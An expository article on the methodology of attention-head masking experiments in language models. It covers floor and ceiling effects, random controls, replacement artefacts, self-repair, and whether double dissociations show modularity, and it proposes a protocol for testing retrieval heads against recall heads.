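In Huang's copying task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right. The off-target task is adding two numbers from 1 to 20, and the model gets 0.0% right.

If a model scores zero on arithmetic before masking, masking cannot lower that score. Masking the copying heads would leave arithmetic accuracy unchanged, but so would masking every head in the model. The difference between the two tasks' drops in accuracy then equals the drop on copying, so any heads that matter to copying will appear to be specialised for it.

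Huang's confidence interval for arithmetic accuracy runs from 0.0% to 0.0% because it comes from repeatedly resampling the 200 answers, all of which are wrong. Even with no correct answers out of 200, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

A score at ceiling is less of a problem because it can still fall, but it may miss moderate damage. On the copying task, the average log-probability of the right word is −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Masking one of Huang's top five heads lowers the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which would reduce the probability to about 29%, but the right word could still be the most probable one every time.

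In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy on a retrieval test from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads left it at 1.00. The paper calls this a double dissociation, but with only one task it is a random-head control. Both scores after masking are at the limits of the scale, so masking random heads may have lowered the model's confidence without changing its accuracy, and the zero does not show whether masking 20 retrieval heads would have been enough. The Qwen2.5 result is more informative about the size of the effect, because masking 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy only to 0.58.

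To avoid floor and ceiling effects, Huang measured damage by the log-probability of the right answer. On arithmetic this averages −7.44, or a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so it has room to fall. But GPT-2 small can barely add, so there is almost no arithmetic ability for masking to damage. A drop in log-probability may only mean that the model has become less likely to produce any number. A good off-target task must be one the unmasked model can do.

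### Held-out examples and random draws

Before masking any heads, Huang divided the 200 copying examples into two halves, one for choosing heads and one for measuring their effects. Without this split, the top five of 144 heads would probably look more important than they are, because some heads rank highly partly by luck. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so luck played only a small part here.

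On the second half, the chosen heads did 0.412 nats of damage on average, more than any of the 1,000 random draws or the 1,000 layer-matched ones. (A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.)

Three of the chosen heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11. Each layer-matched draw therefore took three heads from layer 0 and one each from layers 1 and 11. Huang did not allow a draw to repeat a head or include any of the chosen heads, because either would have made the control less independent.

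These comparisons show that the heads matter to copying. To test whether they matter more to copying than to arithmetic, Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying and compared the result with the same contrast for random heads:

| Measure, in nats except for the p-value | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to arithmetic | 0.273 | 0.094 |
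| Task contrast | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Average task contrast for random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the task contrast | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, masking the chosen heads damaged arithmetic about two-thirds as much as copying, and almost 8% of random sets had a task contrast at least as large. Huang then reran the experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result either way. Masking the chosen heads still damaged copying far more than masking the controls did, but the task contrast shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads clearly matter to copying in this model, but there is no reliable evidence that they are specific to it.

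The result for DistilGPT2 is statistically much stronger, but that model also scores 0.0% on arithmetic. Masking its copying heads may do little damage there because the model has no working method of addition to disrupt. The specificity test also used only heads drawn uniformly at random, even though three of DistilGPT2's five chosen heads are in its first layer. A layer-matched control and an off-target task that the model can do would make this result more convincing.

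Huang masked heads only one at a time, so the damage for a set of five is the average of five separate effects. The 1,000 draws take almost no extra compute because they all reuse the same 144 measurements, but the controls don't show what happens when a model loses several heads at once.

### Damage from the replacement

Huang also acknowledges that some of the damage from zero masking may come from internal states that did not occur in training, a form of what Li and Janson call spoofing. The table gives the damage from Li and Janson's optimal replacement, which does the least damage, as a share of the damage from other methods, for the median component of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual masking.

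| Masking | Minimum damage as a share of measured damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual masking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

Resampling seems to cause more spoofing than mean masking, even though it uses only real outputs of the component. An output taken from another prompt contains information about that prompt, which on this task could point the model towards the wrong name. Zero masking overstates damage the most, and its ranking agrees least with the counterfactual ranking.

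Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why the same replacement can affect two prompts very differently. They studied neurons that help four language models to judge whether a statement is true. Suppose that a neuron's activity is $a$ for one statement and $a'$ for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and let $m$ be the midpoint between them. Replacing the activity with $v$ gives what Ahmad and colleagues call a dose:

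$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives the neuron the value for the opposite answer.

For example, if the neuron's activity is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −4, which pushes it far beyond the value for a false statement. The false statement gets a dose of +4, so the signal that it is false becomes four times as strong. Mean masking would put both doses close to 0 if the average activity was about 4. With resampling, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the replacement.

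The same problem applies to a head's output, although it is a vector rather than a single number. Zero may be close to the normal outputs of one set of heads and far from those of another. Masking the second set could then do more damage even if both sets contribute equally. This would also affect head-set contrasts, even though the sign of a contrast does not depend on the scale used to measure performance.

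Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment with a different kind of masking. Bair and colleagues found that masking their mathematics heads with zeros did similar damage to masking them with averages. Yin and Steinhardt also report that their findings held under other kinds of masking. But in the vision-language model that Jiang and colleagues tested on CogVision, the masking method changed which task looked more damaged.

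*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push a model's internal activity outside its normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways the model does not normally use. Measuring how unusual a replacement is therefore isn't enough to establish whether it is harmless.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. They then tried to identify which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from normal activity did worse than guessing in every model. A test that confined later neurons to their normal ranges worked much better, but became unreliable when each neuron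 stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen studied patching and steering rather than masking, but their results suggest that a replacement that looks normal may still be unsafe.

### Damage that the model repairs

Masking can also understate a head's contribution, because later parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect* when they masked whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla as it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

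Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without counting its influence on later components. Self-repair is the difference between the change in the logit and the change in this direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

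If masking removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

The amount of self-repair varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Some of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Masking a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what the other components have written. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this might account for 30% of self-repair. They advise against zero masking partly because it disturbs the rescaling most.

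Self-repair can make important heads look almost irrelevant. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small has three "name-mover" heads that write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking all three reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, as eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Masking the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

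Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant components that become active when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation doesn't require dormant components to become active. In their experiments, most of the neurons and other components that compensated were already responding to the signal in the unmasked model, and their contribution changed roughly in proportion to how much of the signal was removed. Either account would explain why masking name-movers alone does so little damage.

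For a cross-function comparison, the main difficulty is that the amount of repair is uneven:

- Rushing and Nanda remark that induction heads do not seem to be repaired, unlike name-movers. They present this as an anecdotal observation.
- *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on the Mary-and-John task increased the self-repair of one of its name-movers.
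- Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, masked enough heads in each Pythia model to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution on the same task. The 410-million-parameter model repaired all of the loss, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 logits of damage remained. Smaller models have stronger "copy-suppression" heads, which push down the name that the other heads have retrieved. When less of that name comes through, these heads suppress it less.
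- Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added copying exercises to the training data of small models. The exercises increased induction-head activity, but masking the strongest induction heads then did relatively less damage than in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra activity was spread across redundant heads.

An invented example shows what this can do to the contrasts. Suppose that masking $H_A$ removes 2 logits from task A and 0.5 from task B, that masking $H_B$ does the reverse, and that the model repairs 80% of any loss on task A and nothing on task B:

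| | Remaining drop on task A | Remaining drop on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask $H_A$ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mask $H_B$ | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The task contrast for $H_A$ is now −0.1, although these heads contribute four times as much to task A as to task B. Both head-set contrasts are still positive, because the model repairs the same share of the damage on task A whichever heads are masked. But repair can also depend on which heads are masked. If the model had backups for $H_A$ and none for $H_B$, the drop on task A would be 0.4 from masking $H_A$ and 0.5 from masking $H_B$, so the head-set contrast on task A would also be negative.

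Self-repair can also create a contrast between two sets of heads that contribute equally to retrieval. If other heads can compensate for the first set but not the second, masking the second will do more damage. The second set is then more necessary for retrieval, even though it contributes no more than the first when the model runs normally.

One way to measure a contribution before repair is to mask the heads while holding later components at their normal outputs. When Gong and colleagues masked the name-movers and froze the eight backups in this way, the model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57 logits. They also developed a method for finding backups, which compares a head's effect before and after the researcher masks the main set $S$:

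$$\text{backup score of } u=\text{effect of masking } u \text{ when } S \text{ is already masked}-\text{effect of masking } u \text{ alone}$$

This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the unmasked model.

Masking progressively more heads can also reveal whether other heads compensate for the masked ones. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) masked the heads that Llama 3.1 8B was using for retrieval at each step. Other heads then began to retrieve, including some of the top 20 by the ordinary retrieval score, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 heads were masked. A test that masked only a few heads could have missed most of this drop.

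Single-head tests can miss an effect even when the rest of the model does not compensate for the masked head. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), masking a group of 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B changed many of its answers, but for 85.5% of those questions, masking any single head left the answer unchanged. Masking single heads still reduced the model's preference for its original answer, but too little to change it. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

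### A protocol for a cross-function test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3.1 8B has separate heads for retrieval and for recalling facts from training. The following design would address most of these problems:

1. Choose two tasks that the unmasked model can do but does not do perfectly, for example with accuracies between 60% and 90%. Make the prompts alike. Each could contain the same 5,000 tokens of text followed by a short question, with the answer in the text for one task and known only from training for the other. Record the log-probability of the right answer as well as accuracy.
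2. Divide the questions into one part for choosing heads, one for deciding how many to mask, and one for the final test. Keep questions about the same fact or passage together.
3. Rank the heads for both functions with the same kind of method. Put heads that score highly for both into a third group, so that the two main sets are disjoint, and mask this shared group separately. Take equal numbers of heads for the main sets, from the same layers where possible.
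4. Check that the code masks the intended heads and no others.
5. Mask 5, 10, 20 and 40 heads from each main set and run both tasks every time. Then mask the two sets together to see whether each has been compensating for the other.
6. At each size, mask at least 99 random sets matched to the layers of each main set. These draws should exclude all three groups of chosen heads. Mask the heads in each set together rather than adding up their separate effects. With 99 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.
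7. Calculate both head-set contrasts on the final test questions, with a confidence interval for each. When resampling the questions, keep each question's results under the two masks together. A double dissociation requires both intervals to lie above zero at the size chosen in step 2.
8. Repeat the test with mean masking and with resampled or counterfactual outputs. If one set does surprisingly little damage, hold later components at their normal outputs and measure again.

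The intervals in step 7 account for the choice of questions, but not for the possibility that two arbitrary sets of heads would also differ. To test that, the researcher can pool the two main sets and split them at random into two new ones, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the set it replaces. If many of these random splits produce two positive contrasts as large as the originals, the labels "retrieval" and "recall" explain little. This test works only if the main sets have enough layers in common.

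With two tasks and two kinds of masking, steps 5 and 6 take about 3,200 model evaluations. That is fewer than the 5,120 needed to choose five heads of Llama 3.1 8B by greedy search.

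## From selective damage to claims about modularity

Even if a well-controlled experiment finds a double dissociation between retrieval heads and recall heads, the model may not have a module for each function. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, though, Ma and colleagues write that their results suggest "a modular functional architecture in LLMs akin to that in the human brain".

The claim of modularity is based mainly on a plot of the heads rather than on masking. The plot places heads close together if they rank similarly in importance across the eight functions. The mathematics heads formed their own cluster in Llama and Qwen. Some clustering was inevitable, because the same importance scores determined which heads counted as mathematics heads and where they appeared in the plot. The heads for logical reasoning, inference and decision-making lay close together, which suggests that these three functions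 rely on similar heads. If each function had its own module, those heads should have been further apart.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* treats ablation as conclusive evidence of specialisation, but it also lists two relevant limitations. Ablation mainly tests whether a model needs a component to produce a behaviour, not whether the component is sufficient, and one head can serve several functions depending on the context.

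### Four criteria for modularity

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, cite a definition on which a network is modular if it divides into subnetworks that can operate independently and be combined. That covers several properties, which a model could have separately:

| Criterion | What it would mean for retrieval and recall | A test |
|---|---|---|
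| Little sharing | The two functions use mostly different heads | Compare the overlap between the two sets with chance |
| Independent failure | Either function can fail while the other works normally | Mask each set and test both functions |
| Sufficiency | Retrieval works without the heads for other functions | Keep the retrieval heads and mask the others |
| Distinct computation | Retrieval heads do something that recall heads do not | Predict how a change in the heads' input or output will change the answer |

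A double dissociation is only partial evidence that two functions can fail independently, because masking the heads for one may also badly impair the other, as often happened in BERT.

The other criteria need evidence of their own. Networks and machines whose construction is fully known show how far apart they can be.

### A network with no module for abstract words

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a small neural network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. Two patients with reading disorders motivated the study. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. The traditional interpretation is that the brain must have separate systems for the two kinds of word.

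Plaut and Shallice had built the network two years earlier. They trained it on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". It works in these steps:

1. The letters of a word activate 10 intermediate units, which activate units for features of its meaning, such as "living" or "has duration". These links form the direct pathway.
2. The meaning units also send signals to 10 "clean-up" units, which send signals back. This loop pulls a rough meaning towards the exact meaning of a word that the network knows.
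3. A second network turns the meaning into sounds.

The only built-in difference between the two kinds of word is the number of features. A concrete word has 18.2 on average and an abstract word has 4.7, because Plaut and Shallice assumed that the meaning of an abstract word depends more on its context.

They then removed random connections, 50 times for each location and amount of damage. Here are two of the resulting averages, as percentages of words read correctly:

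| Damage | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 70% of connections from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

This is a double dissociation even by the stricter standard of comparing the two kinds of damage on the same task. The network reads abstract words 17.3 points worse after the first kind of damage than after the second, and concrete words 24.3 points worse after the second than after the first.

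All 40 words use the same units, so the network has no separate part for abstract or concrete words. An abstract word has so few features that it hardly engages the clean-up loop and depends on the direct pathway. A concrete word engages the loop strongly, so the loop can repair its meaning when the direct pathway is damaged. If the loop is badly damaged, the network misreads most concrete words but can still read many abstract words by the direct pathway alone.

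Plaut and Shallice checked this explanation in the undamaged network. As they expected, concrete words drove most clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, while abstract words left them near the middle. They also expected abstract words to have better-organised meanings than concrete words before the clean-up loop acted, but found the opposite.

The table compares unequal amounts of damage. When Plaut and Shallice removed the same share of connections at both locations, damage to the direct pathway impaired performance more on both kinds of word at every level they tried. The stricter form of the double dissociation appears only when light damage at one location is compared with heavy damage at the other. A masking study that removed equal numbers of heads might therefore have found only half of the dissociation.

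### What the dissociation gets right

Bullinaria argues in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the dispute over Plaut's network is largely about the word "module". The two damaged locations contribute differently to the two kinds of word, whether or not anyone calls them modules. A researcher could have correctly concluded from the scores alone that the words did not all depend equally on one resource, but would have been wrong to name the locations after the words they affect most.

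Bullinaria's own experiments support this more modest inference. Bullinaria and Nick Chater trained networks with a single layer of hidden units on regular patterns and exceptions, much like the regular and irregular spellings of English. They then damaged the networks by removing units or connections, shrinking all the weights, or adding noise. In large networks the exceptions always failed first. These networks had no division of labour, and damaging them produced this single dissociation but never the reverse, in which the regular patterns fail first.

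Small networks, however, sometimes produced convincing double dissociations, because a few units can dominate the result. In a network with 30 hidden units, the signal from one unit to an output was often larger than the sum of all the signals reaching that output, because other signals partly cancelled it. Removing such a unit could change an answer completely. This rarely happened with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly requires.

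Language models are far larger, but some of their heads, such as the universal head L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B, have equally outsized effects. Large models can therefore produce this kind of artefact too, and a dissociation that depends on one or two heads needs confirmation in other models.

Bullinaria also describes an exception in large networks. If the irregular items appear much more often in training than the regular ones, the effects of frequency and regularity oppose each other. Damage to the whole network can then produce a strong double dissociation without modules, partly because different types of damage affect the two kinds of item at different rates. Masking studies can reduce this risk by masking both sets of heads in the same way. They should also use tasks whose material is similarly common in the training data, since a model may recall very common facts but have to retrieve rare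 names from the prompt.

One of two contrasting deficits can come from outside the system under study. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, discuss a single network that forms the past tense of both regular and irregular verbs. Deleting connections mainly harms the irregular verbs, while an auditory deficit mainly harms the regular ones because it makes their ending hard to hear. Similarly, a masked head may only help a model to read one kind of question, not to work out the answer.

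Chater rejects double dissociation as a general rule for discovering cognitive structure but does not dismiss the evidence. Some patients read familiar words well but not invented ones, and Chater notes that this single dissociation is already a problem for some neural-network models of reading. What a dissociation rules out depends on the models under consideration. For attention heads, two positive head-set contrasts rule out a single resource whose loss can only harm both tasks. They do not distinguish between two modules, two unequally used pathways, and many heads with overlapping roles.

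### Selective damage by chance

The scores in Plaut's network are averages over 50 lesions, and the scores for individual lesions varied a great deal. Plaut saw this variation as a reason to be cautious about studies of single patients.

In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) pursued the point with a simpler network, which links letters directly to meanings and the meaning units to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then made 100 simulated patients by copying each version ten times and damaging every copy at random. After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage, from 10% to 80% of the connections, some did worse on concrete words. Damage to one set of connections could therefore produce either deficit, depending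 only on which connections were destroyed. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in almost every case.

Malharin and colleagues counted any difference, however small, as a disproportionate deficit, so some of the reversed cases may have been slight. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* explains more generally that performance after random damage follows a bell curve, and that a researcher who looks only at striking cases will select them from its two tails.

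Studies that search for selective heads face the same risk on a much larger scale. Llama 3.1 8B has about nine trillion possible sets of five heads, and masking some of these sets will probably harm one task far more than another even if the five heads do not function as a unit. Testing the chosen set on fresh questions, as Huang did, shows that its effect is real, but not that its heads function as a unit.

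A useful control would run the same search on a distinction that should be irrelevant to how the model works, such as trivia questions with an odd or even number of words. If the search found sets of heads whose masking selectively damaged performance on one of these groups, and the effect held on new questions, then finding a selective set for mathematics would be much weaker evidence of modularity.

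### A chip with no Donkey Kong transistor

Even a perfectly selective and repeatable effect can be misleading about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the processor of the Atari video game console, a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and used the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

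Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped one or two games. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from this, as a neuroscientist might, that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations, for example as parts of a circuit that adds two numbers. One game might depend on an operation that the others never use, but that doesn't make the transistor involved specific to that game.

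The statistical problems with masking studies do not explain this error, because the chip does the same thing every time, the researchers tested every transistor, and a game either starts or does not. If one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and another stops only *Space Invaders*, the result is a perfect double dissociation.

The chip is modular, with separate circuits for fetching instructions, storing values and doing arithmetic, but these circuits do not correspond to individual games. A researcher who starts with a list of games can only sort transistors by game. Similarly, a researcher who starts with eight cognitive functions will sort heads into those eight, even if the model's computation is divided differently.

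Jonas and Kording suggest testing simpler behaviours, because the damage would be easier to interpret if the chip only repeated one arithmetic operation. They also doubt that their labels would hold for other games. Calling something a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" gives no basis for predicting how its loss would affect a fourth game, but calling it "part of the adder" implies that losing it would disrupt any program that adds. A head's label should likewise let a researcher predict which new tasks the model will do worse on when that head is masked. By this standard, the heads in Llama 3.2 that seemed to serve hazardous knowledge had the wrong label, because masking them also ruined performance on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

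### Built-in modules that do not specialise

The chip's designers divided it into modules. A transformer's architecture is also divided, since each head has its own matrices, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes this as a modular structure. Béna and Goodman tested whether this kind of structural division leads to functional division.

The network had two halves, each with 100 densely connected neurons, and each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The halves only needed to exchange whether their digits were odd or even, so each could in principle specialise in recognising its own digit.

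Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually existed, from a single connection each way to all 10,000. They measured structural modularity with a standard index:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

It runs from 0 when the halves are fully connected to almost 0.5 when they are nearly separate. They then measured how much better suited each half was to its own digit than to the other half's digit:

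$$\text{specialisation of half } n=\frac{M(n,\text{own})-M(n,\text{other})}{M(n,\text{own})+M(n,\text{other})}$$

They computed $M$ in three ways. First, they retrained only the output connections of each half, through a narrow layer of five neurons, and tested how well that half could classify each digit. Second, they checked whether a half's activity stayed similar when only the other half's digit changed. Third, they used weight masks, a technique that Róbert Csordás and colleagues had earlier applied to modularity. This meant freezing the trained network and learning which 5% of the weights to keep so that the remaining network performed one subtask as well as possible. $M$ is then the share of the kept weights that lie in a given half.

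On the first two measures, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, meaning fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves existed. On the weight-mask measure, it rose earlier, but not substantially until $Q$ was about 0.4, when 11% of those connections existed. A network with $Q=0.35$ looks clearly divided in structure but could have little or no specialisation.

The weight-mask result needs an extra check because a learned mask can select a working subnetwork from random, untrained weights, and so may create an ability that the original network did not have. Béna and Goodman confirmed that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones, so their masks did reflect something the network had learned. Studies that learn which heads to keep or remove should also compare trained and untrained networks.

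These thresholds come from two small recurrent networks, so they do not carry over to transformers. But transformer heads are not isolated from one another, since they all share the residual stream. Each head has its own matrices, which makes it easy to mask one head at a time but gives no reason to expect one function per head. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise reports that forcing a network's weights into separate clusters reduced its accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training worked better.

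### Simulated aphasia and shared heads

The closest counterpart to Plaut's experiment in large language models is *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which looked for heads whose removal would make a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

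The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who were retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained it to recognise "model scrambles", such as endless repetition, that no patient would produce. They then masked a model's heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's answer resembled the target type. They masked heads cumulatively in this order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, then restored any that were not needed.

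Selective masking worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Masking 101 heads turned Llama-2-13B-chat's fluent Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier-guided search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations, while a learned-mask method in the style of Csordás and colleagues, applied to heads, succeeded in at most 10.

The results do not meet the criterion of little sharing. For 13 combinations of model and story, there was both a Broca set and a Wernicke set, and the two shared a median of 54% of the smaller set's heads. Across all 13 pairs, the number of shared heads was three times what chance would produce. The overlap was already visible in single heads, since those that made an answer more Broca-like also tended to make it more Wernicke-like, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

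The type of impairment also did not carry over to new prompts. The search had adjusted each set of heads until one particular answer sounded like the intended type of aphasia. When models with Broca or Wernicke heads masked responded to other prompts, only one of their 184 scored answers showed the intended type. Their language was still impaired. Across all the successful sets, the masked models answered a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, down from 8.5 before masking. The researchers conclude that language functions can be "successfully isolated to discrete structural circuits", and also that these circuits are densely entangled. The tests on new prompts support only the second conclusion.

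The heads in a set did not act independently either. A median of 83% of the heads in a set each undid the target impairment when restored alone. But the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as model scrambles and only 13% as normal speech. The aphasia-like speech depended on the exact combination of masked heads, so it would be wrong to assign each head a share of a grammar or meaning function.

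This is stronger evidence that functions share heads than a count of heads with several labels, such as the 18% in CogVision, because it includes a comparison with chance and a test on new material. It does not show that all language functions overlap this much, because both targets are forms of broken speech and any head that helps a model write coherently could contribute to both. Retrieval and recall may have less in common, although their heads also overlapped by more than chance in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*.

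### Keeping one function and removing the rest

Masking certain heads shows what a model cannot do without them. To test whether one function's heads are sufficient for that function, a researcher keeps those heads and masks all the others.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) ran this kind of test on individual weights in small networks. They trained each network to calculate $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from two numbers, $a$ and $b$. They silenced each weight in turn and measured how much each of the five answers changed. They then selected the quarter of the weights in each layer that most affected one of the answers, and silenced all the other weights.

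The remaining network still performed well on the chosen rule and did worse on the others. With an L1 penalty during training, which pushes unneeded weights to zero, accuracy on the chosen rule stayed close to that of the full network, but without it the selected weights only partly preserved the rule. The penalty also made the last hidden layer much more specialised. The layer's median score for how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first hidden layer stayed largely shared.

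The loss of the other rules is weaker evidence than the survival of the chosen one. Each rule has its own block of outputs, and Shi and colleagues also silenced output weights. A weight that feeds only the output for $ab$ cannot affect $a+b$, so choosing which weights to keep for $a+b$ tends to remove it. The network would then do badly on $ab$ even if all five rules shared every hidden unit. A language model does not have separate outputs for retrieval and recall.

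Shi and colleagues also report an experiment that comes closer to testing for distinct computation. They connected the extracted parts in a different way and reconstructed one of the learned composite calculations without retraining. If a part performs addition, its result should be useful elsewhere, and the reconstruction suggests that it was.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which developers usually train with weight decay. Weight decay resembles L2, another penalty that Shi and colleagues tried, which shrinks weights without setting them to exactly zero. In their experiments, L2 left larger and less specialised groups of weights than L1 did, and those groups preserved their rules less well.

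For attention heads, the evidence so far is unfavourable. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for one task and masked most of the others, the model did the task poorly. But this would happen in a modular model too, if the masking also removed heads that every task needs. A fairer test would keep a common core $C$, made up of heads that matter to many unrelated tasks. Write $K_A(S)$ for performance on task A when only the heads in $S$ remain. The researcher can then compare

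$$K_A(C\cup H_A)\quad\text{with}\quad K_A(C\cup H_B)\quad\text{and}\quad K_A(C)$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are equally large. Suppose A is retrieval and B is recall. If the model can retrieve with the core and the retrieval heads, but not with the core and the recall heads, then retrieval does not need the recall heads and the core is not enough by itself. Running the same comparison for recall would show whether the independence goes both ways.

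The size of the core matters as much as the scores. If the test succeeds only with 900 of 1,024 heads in the core, the two functions have a few heads of their own and share nearly all the others. If the test keeps only a few heads, the model is far from its normal state, especially under zero masking, so a failure may come from the replacement values. Mean masking and randomly chosen sets of the same size would help show whether the replacement values caused the failure. A success is easier to interpret, because a badly disturbed model is unlikely to retrieve the right answer by accident.

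### Heads as the unit of analysis

All these tests assume that heads are suitable units to count, share or keep, but the parts a model uses could be smaller or larger than a head.

Functional units could be smaller than heads, because each head outputs a vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small) that can carry more than one signal. Suppose a head's output is the sum of a part that matters to retrieval and a part that matters to recall, $a_h=r_h+k_h$. Multiplying $a_h$ by zero removes both parts, so the head looks like a shared component even though the two functions may never interact inside it. Yin and Steinhardt skipped heads with high scores for both functions, which removes such a head from the comparison but doesn't explain what it does.

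A likely example is the head that ranked first as both a concept head and a function-vector head in each of Feucht and colleagues' Llama models. Masking it would disrupt both roles, but the head would add only one to a count of shared heads.

A more precise intervention removes one direction from the output and leaves the rest in place. If $\hat v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the retrieval signal, the new output is

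$$a_h-(a_h^{\top}\hat v)\,\hat v$$

If removing one direction within a head impairs retrieval and leaves recall intact, while removing a different direction does the reverse, the two functions are separate within the head. The method depends on finding the right directions, and it needs random directions as a control. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows why the control is needed. Removing the aphasia direction from the residual stream of a masked model seemed to undo the impairment in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction seemed to do so in 50 or 51. Nearly all the answers after removal of the aphasia direction were scrambled, so the model had not recovered.

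Adding a direction gave clearer results than masking heads. The researchers took the average difference in the residual stream between transcripts of patients and those of healthy speakers, and added it to unmasked models. On prompts not used to choose the layer and strength, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers. With heads masked in the same models, it did so in 1 of 139. The distinction between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia therefore generalised to new prompts when the researchers added directions, but not when they masked heads. This does not prove that the models normally use those directions to produce grammatical or meaningful speech, since adding a direction can make a model imitate a patient without disabling the part that the patient has lost.

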